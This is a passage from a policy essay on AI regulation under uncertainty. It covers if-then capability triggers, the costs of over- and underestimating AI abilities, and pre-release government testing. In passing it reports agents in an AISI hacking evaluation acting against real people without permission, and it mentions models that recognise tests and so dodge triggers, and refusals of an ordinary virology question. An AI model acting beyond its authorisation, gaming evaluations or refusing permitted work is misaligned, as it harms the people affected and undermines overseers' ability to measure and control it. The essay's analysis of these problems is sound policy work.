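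The argument for waiting to regulate is stronger than people who worry about AI sometimes admit. If the royal commission's concern had become a strict law, Britain would have had rules about dust but none about crashes. AI policy may already have a similar problem. Under some rules, the computing power used to train a model determines whether it needs extra care. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may make such thresholds less effective.

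Bad rules are also hard to remove. Firms that have paid to comply don't want new competitors to escape the cost, and agencies rarely ask to be abolished. Even a weak rule can do harm if legislators then regard the matter as settled. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues from the side of those who want strict regulation that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was so weak that passing it could rule out something better for years.

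The main reply is that useful evidence has to be actively sought. Companies have internal test results and stronger systems than the public can use, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet about both. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence. It lists 15 goals for doing so and finds that seven governments, including those of the United States, China and Britain, could do much more. Requiring companies to disclose test results is also less likely than a ban to target the wrong problem, because the results help regulators identify the problem.

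Casper and colleagues cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which industries called for more evidence as a way to put off regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives but a weaker guide to what governments should do about AI, because people remember tobacco and fossil fuels for how badly the delay turned out. A representative sample would also include dangers that never materialised and rules that governments later regretted.

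Another reply is to make early rules easy to undo. A law can let an agency adjust the details, or it can expire after three years unless legislators renew it. Collingridge himself favoured decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought people would inevitably make mistakes about new technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that governments can also change companies' incentives without regulating them directly, for example by encouraging insurance. An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to find out what a model can do.

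People who disagree about waiting may agree about all of this and differ only over $p$. Let $H$ be the harm that a rule would prevent during the wait if the ability exists, and $K$ the cost of the rule if it doesn't. Ignoring the cost of a rule that turns out to be needed, acting now is better when

$$\frac{H}{K} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

An official who thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system has a dangerous ability should regulate if the harm from failing to act on a real ability is greater than the cost of a needless rule. One who puts the chance at 5% should regulate only if that harm is more than 19 times the cost. If someone has already demonstrated the ability, the second official will think it prudent to demand a much stronger case for a rule than is needed.

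### Rules that a measured ability sets off

A government can reduce the problem by agreeing on a rule before anyone needs it. In an *if–then commitment*, a company or legislature decides in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, certain safeguards must follow. The slow work of drafting and preparing then happens while the danger is still hypothetical. If a law like the SAFE AI Act needs 18 months to take effect, those months can pass before a dangerous model exists. Once a model reaches the trigger, the remaining delay is the time it takes to test the model and apply the safeguards.

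Such a rule can also win support both from people who expect dangerous models next year and from people who expect them in 2045, since the second group expects it to impose almost no burden for a long time. They do need to agree on what would count as having the ability, which is often harder than it sounds. For example, OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "hardened" targets, a word that two security experts could easily apply differently.

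Most existing commitments of this kind come from the companies themselves. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set, and the actions they call for when a model crosses a threshold. There is little evidence on whether they reduce risk, because outsiders can seldom check how companies apply them. A company under competitive pressure can also rewrite its own framework, which a law would prevent.

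The more basic weakness is that the rule depends on the test. If the test's budget is too small, or the model recognises the test, the trigger never fires and people believe the system is working. A rule can also cover only abilities that somebody has thought of. Capability triggers therefore need the margins described earlier, and they work best for dangers that people already understand reasonably well, such as hacking. They help less with slow changes to work or politics, where it would be hard to decide what to test.

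Critics of triggers based on computing power tend to overlook that a company knows before training begins roughly how much computing power it will use, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator could use computing power to decide which models to test, and then use the test results to decide what to do about them.

### Acting on an overestimate

Officials can also act on a mistaken belief that AI has an ability. If the official in the first example were 95% sure that AI had an ability it lacked, the estimated risk would be 1.44% instead of 0.3%, almost five times the correct estimate.

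In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions. The delay probably did little direct harm, but OpenAI lost some credibility, and people who doubt a newer warning can point to GPT-2.

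Precautions also burden people who would have used the system well. A biologist may find that a model refuses an ordinary question about a virus, and a small software firm that wasn't selected for access to Mythos Preview couldn't use it to find flaws in its own products. Money and attention are limited, so a health agency that prepares for an AI-assisted epidemic may have less left for ordinary ones.

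After the laboratory trial found that AI had helped novices very little, most forecasters lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, but only slightly, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect such an outbreak to be about twice as likely. A small revision is reasonable, since the trial tested untrained people with the models of one summer. But because the revision was small, a policy based on the earlier, higher estimates would probably have stayed in place.

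News reports can lead officials into the same error. Some coverage of Zero Energy said that AI had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9 points out that this claim compares attacking a network with building one. An official who took the claim literally might conclude that anyone with a subscription could break into any company network, but AISI had not tested the public version of the model or a network with a security team monitoring it.

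Underestimating a capability can lead to harm that is harder to reverse than the harm from overestimating it. A government can lift a needless restriction, with some political difficulty, but it can't undo an epidemic or recall an open-weight model. That is a good argument for leaning towards caution where the harm would be very large and permanent. It doesn't justify caution about everything, because officials could use the same reasoning to restrict any new technology whose worst case they can imagine.

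### What would shorten the delays

Governments can learn about a model before the public does by testing it before release. AISI and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 this way in late 2024. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between November 10 and 13, 2026, the week before OpenAI launched it, and published the results on December 1. British officials could know about the ability before any customer could use the model, and everyone else could read about it two and a half weeks after the tests ended. Medical papers on language models, by comparison, appeared an average of 18 months after the model's release.

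Early testing has limits. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so companies could presumably stop cooperating. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice law. Tests before release can also miss capabilities that later versions or better setups make possible, as the second version of Mythos Preview showed. Testing can be dangerous too. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI's own agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident and then tightened the security of its test systems.

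Good tests are also becoming hard to build. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build tests for them, shortly before an August 1 deadline for new American testing standards. AISI spent five months of work on the Zero Energy range, but the results showed only that the two newest models exceeded its difficulty, not by how much.

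Requiring companies to report capabilities would help with unreleased models, which outsiders can test only by invitation. ARI complains in its letter that companies have not been fully open about incidents with these models, and that the public and lawmakers have no real insight into what the models can do. Several jurisdictions have introduced reporting rules, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers them too recent to judge. Companies will also tend to report results from the tests they chose to run. A reporting requirement would be more useful if it covered the token budget, tools and model version, so that officials could see how far a score might be from the model's real limit.

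Annual assessments are too slow for this subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, states that AI agents can reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's May figure for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate. "Reliably" may mean something stricter than 80%, but a legislator who relied on the report's figure that spring probably underestimated the model Anthropic had already built by several doublings.

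The year before, in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio's team had announced shorter Key Updates between the annual editions because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report. Governments have also produced quick assessments of single models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation of an open-weight model, provisionally found that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

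There's no evidence yet on whether frequent updates change what officials believe. They might not, since people tend to revise their views too little even when they often see new information. A study could easily test this by asking legislators, before and after they receive an update, what AI can do, and comparing their answers with those of colleagues who didn't receive it.

In the meantime, testing institutes could put a date on each assessment after which readers should check it before relying on it. A date three months out would have been too late for the statement that no model could finish Cooling Tower.
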